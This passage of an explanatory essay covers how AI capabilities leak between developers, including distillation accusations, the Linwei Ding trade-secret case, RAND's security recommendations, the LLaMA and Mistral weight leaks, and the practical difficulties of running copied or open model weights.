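None of the three laboratories had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. DeepSeek had responded to an earlier suspicion that it trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. It told the reviewers of its paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although its base model had been trained on AI-generated text already on the web. Tunstall could not be certain of this, but thought other groups' results showed that R1 could be explained without such copying. The DAPO paper supports him on the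 method, but it cannot show what DeepSeek did.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation in a joint advisory. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three, called distillation the core of the companies' strategy, and alleged that DeepSeek had used American models to train R1 and V3. But every Claude, Gemini and Grok model listed for DeepSeek came out after January 2025, so those models could have helped train later versions but not the R1 described in DeepSeek's first paper. The list also includes two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so earlier copying remains possible.

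China's foreign ministry dismissed the advisory as "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry did not deny that Chinese companies used distillation. It called the technique neutral and common among developers everywhere, including American ones, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. This description is accurate, and Anthropic had said much the same, but it does not address the fraudulent accounts.

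Researchers have also disputed how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot of building a powerful new model, Kimi K3, by copying. Several experts objected that the officials had shown no evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, as Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. The September advisory alleged more specifically that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. By October, Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic's figures nor the government's measured how much distillation had contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

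DeepSeek's results suggest that a distilled model can be a starting point for further training. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, concluded from the accusations that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", but that would follow only if they did nothing else. Distillation may also leave them only a short distance behind. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

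## Stolen documents, departing staff and the protection of training methods

Distillation can give a rival some of a model's abilities, but it does not show how the developer trained the model. To learn that, a rival needs the developer's files or staff. The trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, produced a detailed public record of an employee who copied files while looking for a new career in China.

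### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped the chips in its data centers run AI tasks efficiently. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. At trial, the government put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The government charged 105 of them as trade secrets.

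These documents described the machinery that trains AI models. They covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), the systems that hold TPUs and the more common GPUs, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The indictment's summary of the trade secrets mentions neither model weights nor the methods and data behind any particular model. Khan's is therefore the nuclear case closest to Ding's, because both men took plans for producing an input, enriched uranium or compute, rather than a bomb design or a training recipe.

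### Two startups

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a young technology company in Beijing, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer. Ding spent the following winter in China. The Wire China, which covered the trial in detail, reports that he and Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, planned to buy a large number of Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. They met three well-known investment firms in April 2023, but none invested. One firm wanted a deeper explanation of how they would implement the plan before judging whether it was feasible.

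Ding left Rongshu that spring and started his own company, Zhisuan. It joined a startup program run by the investment firm MiraclePlus, which took a 7 percent stake in return for funding. Ding had two full-time employees and one part-time employee. In November 2023 he presented the company to investors in Beijing. According to a document he circulated a few days later, the company's staff had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and "just need to replicate and upgrade it".

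Google did not find the earlier uploads until the end of December, after someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to China.

### The verdict and the sentence

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

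On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. By October he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. That month the US government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities connected with MiraclePlus, listed in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

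### Whether anyone used the files

Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, though he did download them to his own laptop in December 2023. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) summarizes a defense memo citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup off the ground. The defense had good reason to stress that finding, but Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling on the espionage counts, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

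The prosecution tied the files more closely to the startups, arguing that Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. It also alleged that a product video he sent to MiraclePlus actually showed him explaining Google's technology. If so, Google's work helped him raise money, even though he had built nothing with it.

The documents may still have been useful. Ding had a tiny staff, and the FBI searched his home six weeks after his presentation. We don't know what a large company with its own chip designers could have done with the same 14,000 pages.

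The expert witnesses disagreed about how useful the documents would be. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), a prosecutor told the jury that the government's experts had testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years. Steve Novak, an expert for the defense, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. As in the Wen Ho Lee case, each side called experts supporting its argument, and nobody had tested either opinion. Both could be partly right, since a team may skip much of the design work and still be unable to build the whole system.

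Before the thefts began, a recruiter helping Ding apply for jobs in China told him that one company's technical staff thought Google employees might not adapt well elsewhere, because Google's systems were mostly self-developed and highly integrated. Google's documents may be hard to use elsewhere for the same reason. Many of those Ding took described TPUs, but he and Yuan planned to buy Nvidia chips. They would have had to work out which of Google's choices made sense for different hardware, much as Pakistan's engineers had to judge which of Urenco's choices suited their own factories.

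### Knowledge that leaves with an employee

Rongshu also wanted Ding to explain what he knew. In August 2022 Yuan sent him a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal website and asked whether he knew a certain library there. Ding said he knew it completely. Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's software staff about it at their next meeting, but Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that once a person had left the job, it applied to the documents but not to knowledge.

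His contract with Google required him to keep the company's confidential information secret, whether or not he had it on paper. But a company cannot search a former employee's memory the way it can search a laptop for files. It would also be hard to say which of an engineer's habits belong to the employer and which are ordinary professional skill.

Court records therefore give a distorted picture of how know-how leaves a company, because prosecutors can count uploaded pages, while a conversation at a new employer usually leaves no comparable trace. In their RAND report on protecting AI developers' methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees as a distinct risk. Their example is the 2025 indictment of a Chinese engineer at a large American technology company, whose details match Ding's. The example is imperfect, because he was still at Google when he copied the files and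 the charges concerned documents. The report's more general point is that former employees carry much of their knowledge in their heads and may not realize that some of it is proprietary.

Someone who changes jobs can give the new employer much more than a stolen file can. Ding could have answered questions about Google's software and perhaps recognized problems he had seen before. Collins's successful laser builders had this kind of contact. Such contact conveys both explicit knowledge that the old employer withheld and tacit knowledge that nobody there had written down.

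### What RAND means by an algorithmic insight

RAND calls what a developer should protect "algorithmic insight", which covers new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include discoveries about how to train a base model, improve it afterward, and run the finished model more cheaply or get better answers from it. They exclude weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public. The definition includes an idea and the practical knowledge needed to carry it out, so it does not separate explicit from tacit knowledge.

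They name four properties that affect how easily an insight can leak:

| Property | Easier to steal | Harder to steal |
|---|---|---|
| Size and complexity | A trick that takes a few sentences to explain | A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Many engineers need it for their work | A small research team can keep it to itself |
| Medium and location | Copies in code, documents, slides and messages | Held in fewer places |
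| Observability | Visible in how the model behaves | Leaves no sign outside the company |

An insight is also more valuable to a thief if it works for many kinds of model and hardware, and if it will be a long time before others discover it or something better replaces it. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, others perhaps for years.

The paper found no strong relation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Its main example is the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models. Workshop participants thought someone could have leaked it in a casual conversation at a party. However, Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, so its history doesn't show how far a rival could have got with only an overheard description.

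### Twenty experts and the human channel

Much of the report's assessment of threats comes from 20 experts whom RAND consulted for a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely. They rated how feasible different methods of theft were for attackers ranging from amateurs to the most capable states, and how well precautions would work. RAND also interviewed eight experts individually.

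The report describes 44 methods of attack, 38 of which come from RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights. The six additions mostly concern people or what an observer can see and hear. One is elicitation, in which someone draws information out of an employee through seemingly harmless conversation. Researchers are used to discussing their work openly at conferences and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

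The participants consistently gave the highest priority to attacks through people, such as recruiting insiders and taking advantage of careless talk. They also worried about computer intrusion, and thought even amateurs could exploit some common weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A developer that concentrated on stopping one kind of attack would therefore leave itself open to the other.

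The panel was better qualified to judge how information gets out than what a rival could do with it. Most of its members specialized in security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. The authors did not try to measure the effect of any particular theft.

### Short enough to overhear, hard to use

The tacit-knowledge argument may be weaker for AI if a few sentences can contain a very valuable insight, because a rival would not need years of practice or an exchange of staff to use it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen recipe is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. Someone who lacks these might still sell it to a better-equipped buyer.

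Short insights leak more easily than long ones, and they are more useful to recipients who already have the relevant skills. The French could use the short British hint about the hydrogen bomb because they had nearly solved the problem already. In AI, the developers just behind the leader could probably make the best use of a leaked sentence, because they already have most of the necessary skills.

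Conversation can also convey more than short ideas, so RAND's case for paying attention to people is stronger if tacit knowledge matters in AI. An overheard remark would give a rival one idea, while a new colleague could also explain why the first attempt to use it had failed.

The authors point out that stolen weights provide one finished model, whereas a stolen insight may improve every model the thief trains later. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had learned of the method before its publication could have made all of its own language models much easier to use.

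### What a stolen recipe is worth in compute

Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that the compute required halved about every eight months. Over a year, that is a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which they round to 3. A developer with this year's methods can therefore do with 1,000 chips what would have taken about 3,000 with last year's.

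Researchers call the result effective compute. If *C* is the physical compute and *A* the efficiency of the methods, then

effective compute = *C* × *A*

Suppose a thief steals a recipe that is *t* years ahead of its own and manages to reproduce a share *f* of the improvement. Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to measure that share on a logarithmic scale. The thief's effective compute then grows by a factor of

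3^(*f* × *t*)

A thief who gets the full benefit of a recipe one year ahead gains a factor of 3. One who gets half the benefit gains a factor of √3, or about 1.7, because multiplying by 1.7 twice gives roughly 3.

| Lead of the stolen recipe | Thief reproduces all of the gain | Thief reproduces half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One year | 3 | 1.7 |
| Two years | 9 | 3 |

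Missing know-how can reduce the benefit by lowering *f*, if the thief never gets some parts of the recipe to work, or by delaying the thief. If the thief would have made the same discoveries independently in a year and needs two months to make the stolen recipe work, the advantage lasts ten months.

Half is an illustration, because nobody has measured what share of a stolen recipe a typical rival could reproduce. The threefold figure is an average for the whole field, including published methods. One company's secrets might be worth much more than a year of average progress, or almost nothing if its rivals had already found equivalents. The research ends in 2023, before reasoning models such as R1.

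### If progress comes mainly from scale

Spying on methods matters less if AI improves mainly because developers use more compute. A rival could then learn every technique and still fall behind for lack of chips, much as the Soviets had a bomb design before they had the plutonium to build it.

RAND's figures give this argument some support. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year and methods have improved threefold, so effective compute has grown about fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 60 percent of that growth and methods for about 40 percent. A developer whose compute grew at the leaders' rate would gain a factor of 3 in about eight months, and a factor of 1.7 in about four, without stealing anything.

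But 40 percent is still a large share, and not every developer can increase its compute that fast. A company that cannot buy enough chips has even more reason to want better methods. Better methods multiply the effect of whatever compute a developer has, so they help a developer with few chips as well as one with many, whereas in the bomb programs a better design was no substitute for plutonium.

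Stealing the leader's training methods may not be enough for a rival with far less compute to catch up. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute, using last year's methods that are a third as efficient, has a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute. Stealing the latest recipe and reproducing it completely would triple this to a tenth, but the rival would still be far behind.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer DeepSeek as an example of good methods making up for limited hardware. Its models reportedly took about a tenth of the compute and budget of the leading American ones. But they also note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and trials. They cite analysts' estimates that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek's methods may have been very efficient, but it developed them with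 far more equipment than one would guess from the $5.6 million figure.

The scale argument also assumes that a thief could steal only methods. Running thousands of chips as a single machine takes its own know-how, and Ding's files were about how to do it. If progress depends mainly on scale, a rival with plenty of chips could gain more from data center plans than from a new training technique.

### Compartmentalization and its cost

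Training methods are hard to keep secret because many people know them and some are short enough to remember. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still think developers can greatly reduce the risk of leaks with practical measures, many of which other industries already use.

Their main recommendation is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that each employee has access only to the parts needed for the job. The report sets out five levels of security, each for a more capable attacker:

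| Level | Attacker | Division of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No special measures |
| 2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | Informal sharing with teams that need to know |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of authorized staff |
| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Encryption separates the compartments |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

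Dividing a recipe among employees prevents any one of them from taking all of it to a rival. It could also make whatever an employee takes harder to use, because the rival would have nobody to explain how the parts fit together.

Each level hinders research more than the one before. The authors expect the first two to have little effect and the third to have a noticeable one. At the fourth level, a company would restrict travel, remote work and what its staff publish. The fifth would rule out remote work on protected insights and might require staff to live on site. The authors acknowledge that the fifth level is a poor fit for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

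Physicists on the Soviet bomb project similarly had to work out results that Kurchatov already had. An AI developer that divided its staff too strictly might run the same experiment twice. It might also be slower to notice a fault like the duplicate random seeds in SmolLM3's training if the people who could see the symptom were not allowed to see the code.

RAND's experts agreed that protecting insights requires compartmentalization, but argued about measures that would seriously reduce productivity. Most on both sides accepted that there was a threat and that strong security would slow work down, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity for a particular company.

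The value of protecting a training method depends partly on how long it has to stay secret. If an insight is useful for twelve months and a company keeps it secret for eleven, the company loses little when a rival gets it. Partial protection also has some value when measured in compute. If compartmentalization limits a thief to half the gain, on a logarithmic scale, from a recipe one year ahead, the thief's effective compute grows by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.

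Ding's case suggests that even modest measures could help, though it also shows their limits. To argue that Google had not taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets, his lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 people at the company could open many of the 105 documents. According to the indictment, however, Google restricted the trade secrets to staff whose work concerned them. If the lawyers were right, fewer people could have copied the files under a stricter need-to-know rule. Such a rule might not have stopped Ding, whose job gave him authorized access to confidential information about the data centers' hardware and software.

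## Copied model weights: the LLaMA and Mistral leaks and open releases

The documents that Ding copied could at most have helped someone build the systems used to train a model. A thief with a finished model's weights could skip the training if the files are complete and can run outside the company that produced them. Two leaks and many open releases provide evidence on both conditions.

### Why weights are worth stealing

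*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes the weights as the product of everything expensive in training, including compute, data and improvements in method. Someone who wanted to reproduce the weights would need all of these inputs. The paper cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

According to RAND, someone who copied the weights would need only compute for inference and the architecture, which is the structure of the model before training. RAND estimated that inference would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It thought a company would find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, for much the same reasons that a training method is, and that an attacker might also infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that weights can reveal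 some of the methods used to produce them.

RAND based its report partly on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. It recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access. It judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

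### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, in February 2023. It published a paper about the models but gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A member of the online forum 4chan soon shared the files publicly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and appeared to be asking websites to remove the files, but anyone could already have obtained a copy.

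Most people still lacked the hardware, since models of this kind usually needed several specialized chips that cost $8,000 or more each. On March 10, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It used quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. With four bits per weight, the smallest model took up about 4 GB.

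The programmer Simon Willison ran that model on his laptop the same night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Meta had reported that the larger of the two outperformed OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, also reported that on March 12 someone ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token. The next day someone else ran it on a phone at 26 seconds per token.

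Gerganov had relevant experience because he had already written a similar program for a speech recognition model. He needed only days to black-box that experience in a program that Willison and the others could download, so they did not need it themselves.

Adapting the model was cheap too. On March 13 a group at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, reported paying less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples and less than $100 to train LLaMA on them for three hours on eight chips. In a blind comparison, five of the researchers preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

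That was a small test by Alpaca's developers, who warned that Alpaca often stated falsehoods. They credited Meta's release and did not mention the leak, so they probably had permission to use the weights. Alpaca therefore shows how little money someone with the weights needed to change what the model could do, rather than what the leak made possible.

### A Mistral model leaked by a customer's employee

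Meta had wanted outside researchers to run LLaMA, but the French company Mistral had not prepared its leaked model for the public. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on Hugging Face as "miqu-1-70b" around January 28, 2024. People began running the model before they knew who had made it. One clue to its origin was that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models.

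In early tests, users found the leaked model as good as Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, or better in most respects, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. On January 31 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and described the files as "a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model". He suggested in a comment under the post that the user might consider attribution, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

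The leaked files were enough for strangers to run the model without Mistral's help. But Mistral had trained it from Llama 2, a Meta model whose weights were already public, so users already had software that could run it. LLaMA's architecture was public too. The two leaks are good evidence that people can quickly use a copied model of a familiar kind, but little evidence that they could do the same with an unfamiliar architecture. Both models were also small by current standards.

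### What it takes to run a copy

Besides the weights and the architecture, a copier needs a tokenizer, inference software and chips with enough memory. To answer a question, the software first puts it into the prompt format the model learned in training, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The tokenizer, a small file that assigns a number to each token, then converts the formatted text into numbers. The software combines these numbers with the weights, layer by layer in the architecture's order, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

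DeepSeek-V3, the model behind R1, fits in the memory of one server with eight chips. Its 671 billion parameters occupy 671 GB at one byte each. Eight chips of 141 GB each provide 1,128 GB, which leaves 457 GB for the calculation and for intermediate results that the software keeps as the text grows. Companies can buy such servers ready-made. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, a guide to running a later Chinese model with a trillion parameters, recommends eight chips of this type, Nvidia's H200. That model is built on DeepSeek-V3's architecture and fits because its developer stored each weight in four bits instead of eight.

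Training takes far more calculation. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, none of which a copier has to repeat.

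Running the model takes about 2 × *N* operations per token, because the software multiplies by each active weight once and adds the result. For DeepSeek-V3 this is 74 billion operations, so someone who copied the weights could process about 44 trillion tokens before using as many operations as the training did. This comparison is rough because it leaves out DeepSeek's earlier experiments, which would make the saving larger, and ignores that chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time, which would make it smaller.

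### Serving many users

How much the compute for inference limits a thief depends on how many people will use the copy. Suppose each user needs 10,000 tokens a day and the cost is half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's estimate:

| Users | Tokens per day | Cost per day | Time until inference uses as many operations as training DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | $50 | About 12,000 years |
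| 1 million | 10 billion | $50,000 | About 12 years |
| 100 million | 1 trillion | $5 million | About 6 weeks |

A thief could run the model for a thousand specialists at very little cost, but would need a great many chips to offer it to the public or have it do a large share of a country's office work. Agents that work on long tasks can use far more than 10,000 tokens a day, so even a small organization might need more hardware than the table shows.

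Inference has become cheaper, however. In August 2025, hosting companies typically charged $0.69 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights (Artificial Analysis, 2025). That is about a seventh of the price in the table, although gpt-oss-120b is much smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

### The same weights at different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own machines and sell access to it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found 23 companies offering DeepSeek's V3 or R1 in late 2025. In one comparison, customers who switched between hosts based on speed could get output from a later version, V3.2, about 90 percent faster on average than from DeepSeek's own service. The researchers work for the company whose comparison service supplied the data, and they did not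 test whether the answers were equally good.

Artificial Analysis did test this for gpt-oss-120b shortly after OpenAI released it in August 2025. It gave the model the 2025 edition of the AIME mathematics contest 32 times at each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores, and added new ones five days later:

| Host | First results | August 20 |
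|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Fireworks and four others | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |

The contest has 30 questions, so Azure's median was four questions below the best. A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM, a free program for serving language models. That version ignored the setting for how long the model reasons, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed this within days. Another host, CompactifAI, scored only 36.7 percent, but it sells heavily compressed versions of models, so it was not really running the same weights.

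*DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of a small Meta model and compared their answers with those of a reference copy. Some hosts' answers diverged more than others. The paper treats this as evidence that the hosts used different settings, not that their answers were worse.

### Why Kimi K2 failed at other hosts

Moonshot AI found larger differences with Kimi K2, an open-weight model it had designed to use software tools such as search engines. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a strict format, which another program reads and carries out. A small mistake that wouldn't stop a person from understanding a sentence can make a tool request useless.

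In its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI sent 4,000 prompts to each host of its K2 model and compared the responses with those of its own service. In November 2025, four outside hosts of one version of K2 matched Moonshot's service, with every tool request in the correct format. For four other hosts and two free programs, vLLM and SGLang, only 72 to 76 percent of tool requests were in the correct format. Two more hosts failed because their copies often used a tool when Moonshot's did not, or the reverse.

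Moonshot competes with these hosts, so it had a commercial reason to publicize their mistakes. But it published half of the test prompts and the scoring program, which lets hosts check the results. The four perfect scores are also evidence that Moonshot had not kept part of the model to itself. Outsiders could get full performance on this test from the public weights, so the other hosts' problems must have come from how they ran the model.

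vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a programmer looked for those problems. On his first attempt, K2 produced 218 usable tool requests, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service. He found three causes:

- For security reasons, vLLM ignored a setting it did not recognize. As a result, it left out the marker that opens the model's turn, and K2 often continued the user's text instead of answering.
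- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data format. K2's prompt template could not handle this format and inserted a piece of computer code into the conversation.
- K2 expected the labels on earlier tool requests to follow a certain pattern. If they did not, it sometimes imitated the wrong pattern, and vLLM then discarded the request.

Moonshot's own service did not have the third problem because it renamed the labels before passing a conversation to the model. Nobody could have learned this from the weights. Moonshot's engineers explained it when the programmer asked, and also corrected the prompt template. With these changes, K2 on vLLM produced about 1,000 usable requests. Most of the remaining gap came from requests for tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot prevented these with a program called the Enforcer, which vLLM did not yet have.

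The renaming step resembles the short leads in Collins's laser. It was easy to describe once someone had asked, but an outsider would not have known to ask. It also suggests that RAND's list of only two requirements is incomplete, because a copier with the weights, the architecture and plenty of chips could still have got fewer than a fifth of the tool requests that Moonshot did.

Moonshot AI later concluded that such problems were widespread. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied its K2.6 model, attributes many of the odd test scores users had seen to wrong values for settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks the next token. Moonshot made its own service enforce the right values, but then found subtler differences between its results and those of many other hosts. It published a broader set of tests, which took about 15 hours on two servers,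 and began giving hosts early access to new models. It argued that the knowledge to run open weights correctly must be open too.

### Recovering what OpenAI left out

OpenAI also published guidance for hosts. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) explained that OpenAI had trained the gpt-oss models on its own prompt format, Harmony, and that they would perform worse without it. Hosts also had to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it between tool requests. OpenAI supplied sample programs and tests but did not describe the tools the models had used to achieve some of their published scores.

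Those tools made a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, OpenAI reported 62.4 percent for gpt-oss-120b, while the public leaderboard showed 26 percent. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) found that in the leaderboard run the model had tried 860 times to use a file-editing tool it had not been given.

Mavrin realized that these attempts were traces of the model's training. He gave the smaller gpt-oss-20b tasks but no tools, and recorded which tools it tried to use. When he asked it to list its tools, it named more than 170, but it had tried to use only a few of them. He supplied those few and wrote a program that used Harmony directly. The model then scored 60.4 percent at high effort, close to OpenAI's published 60.7 percent.

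Mavrin used the model itself to recover some of what its developer had left out, much as Open-R1's contributors could use R1 to replace missing data. But he also relied on things a thief might not have, including OpenAI's public description of Harmony and a published score against which he could check his results. As of March 2026, seven months after the release, he knew of nobody else who had reproduced OpenAI's results with tools. That could be because the problem was hard or because few people had tried.

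### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Outsiders have since become much faster at putting large open-weight models to use, even those with new architectures. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in mid-July 2026 and released the weights on July 27. vLLM and SGLang could both run it that day. At four bits per weight, K3's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the model barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. vLLM's setup guide, *Kimi K3*, recommends several machines for production traffic.

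K3 was hard for inference software to support. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), its design differs from convention in almost every place where such software makes assumptions. For example, inference software normally stores intermediate results for every earlier token to reuse them, but most of K3's layers keep a fixed-size summary and overwrite it with each new token. The vLLM team had to redesign part of its program to save copies of this summary at useful points.

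Five days before the weights came out, vLLM (2026) wrote that it was completing support for K3 with Moonshot and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that Moonshot also published some of the software it used to run K3. Because outsiders had the developer's help, the same-day support doesn't show how fast they could work without it.

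Outsiders also improved on what Moonshot provided, so skill in running large models is evidently not confined to the companies that train them. An independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, rewrote one of Moonshot's routines to run faster on an older Nvidia chip, and within a day the vLLM team had tested his changes and adapted them for newer chips. vLLM and the company Inferact also trained a small model to draft K3's next few tokens, which K3 then checks all at once. This raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second.

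Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026. vLLM again supported the model from the first day, including its sparse attention, which reduces computation by consulting only part of the earlier text for each new token.

### Weights from a company's private systems

Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would have a harder task than Moonshot's partners. An open release comes in a standard file format with instructions, and often with the developer's help. A closed model's files may work only with the company's private software or its own chips, such as Google's TPUs.

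The chips are probably the smaller problem, because a program can rearrange the weights for different hardware. Willison notes that most AI developers leave others to convert their open models to other formats, so many people outside these companies have practice converting them. Running a converted copy efficiently would take more work, but a thief with few users could accept a slow one.

An unfamiliar architecture would be harder. The dimensions of the weight tables show much of how a model fits together, but not every rule for combining the tables. The inference code contains those rules, so engineers without it would have to try different possibilities. A serious mistake would produce obvious nonsense, but a smaller one might only make the model slightly worse, as happened at Azure. If the developer sells access to the same model, the thief could check for such mistakes by comparing the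 copy's answers with the original's, but this would not be possible for an unreleased model.

No public case shows how long this would take, because the leaked models had familiar architectures and the programmer who fixed K2 could ask Moonshot's engineers for help. Outsiders have found and corrected most of the known faults in days or months, so a capable team would probably need weeks or months rather than years. The copy might also be useful long before every fault was fixed. Despite its fault at Azure, gpt-oss-120b answered 24 of the 30 contest questions correctly, whereas a bomb with a comparable fault might not have exploded.

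A thief's gain also depends on what is available for free. RAND noted that the case for protecting a model is weaker if people can get similar capabilities elsewhere. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) conceded that K3 still trailed the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A thief able to run either of those could have run K3 legally, so stealing one would have provided only the capabilities K3 lacked. That difference could still matter a great deal if it included a dangerous ability. But as better open models came out, the stolen copy would lose its advantage unless the thief could improve it or steal a newer one.

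## Whether a copied model can supply the missing research skill

Stolen documents would not seem to include the skill of making the next model, but stolen weights might, because models now do research, including research on how to train models. If the weights contain part of a researcher's judgment, a thief who copies them gets that judgment too. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi would have expected weights to lack this skill, since they called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into machines.

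### Choosing the next experiment

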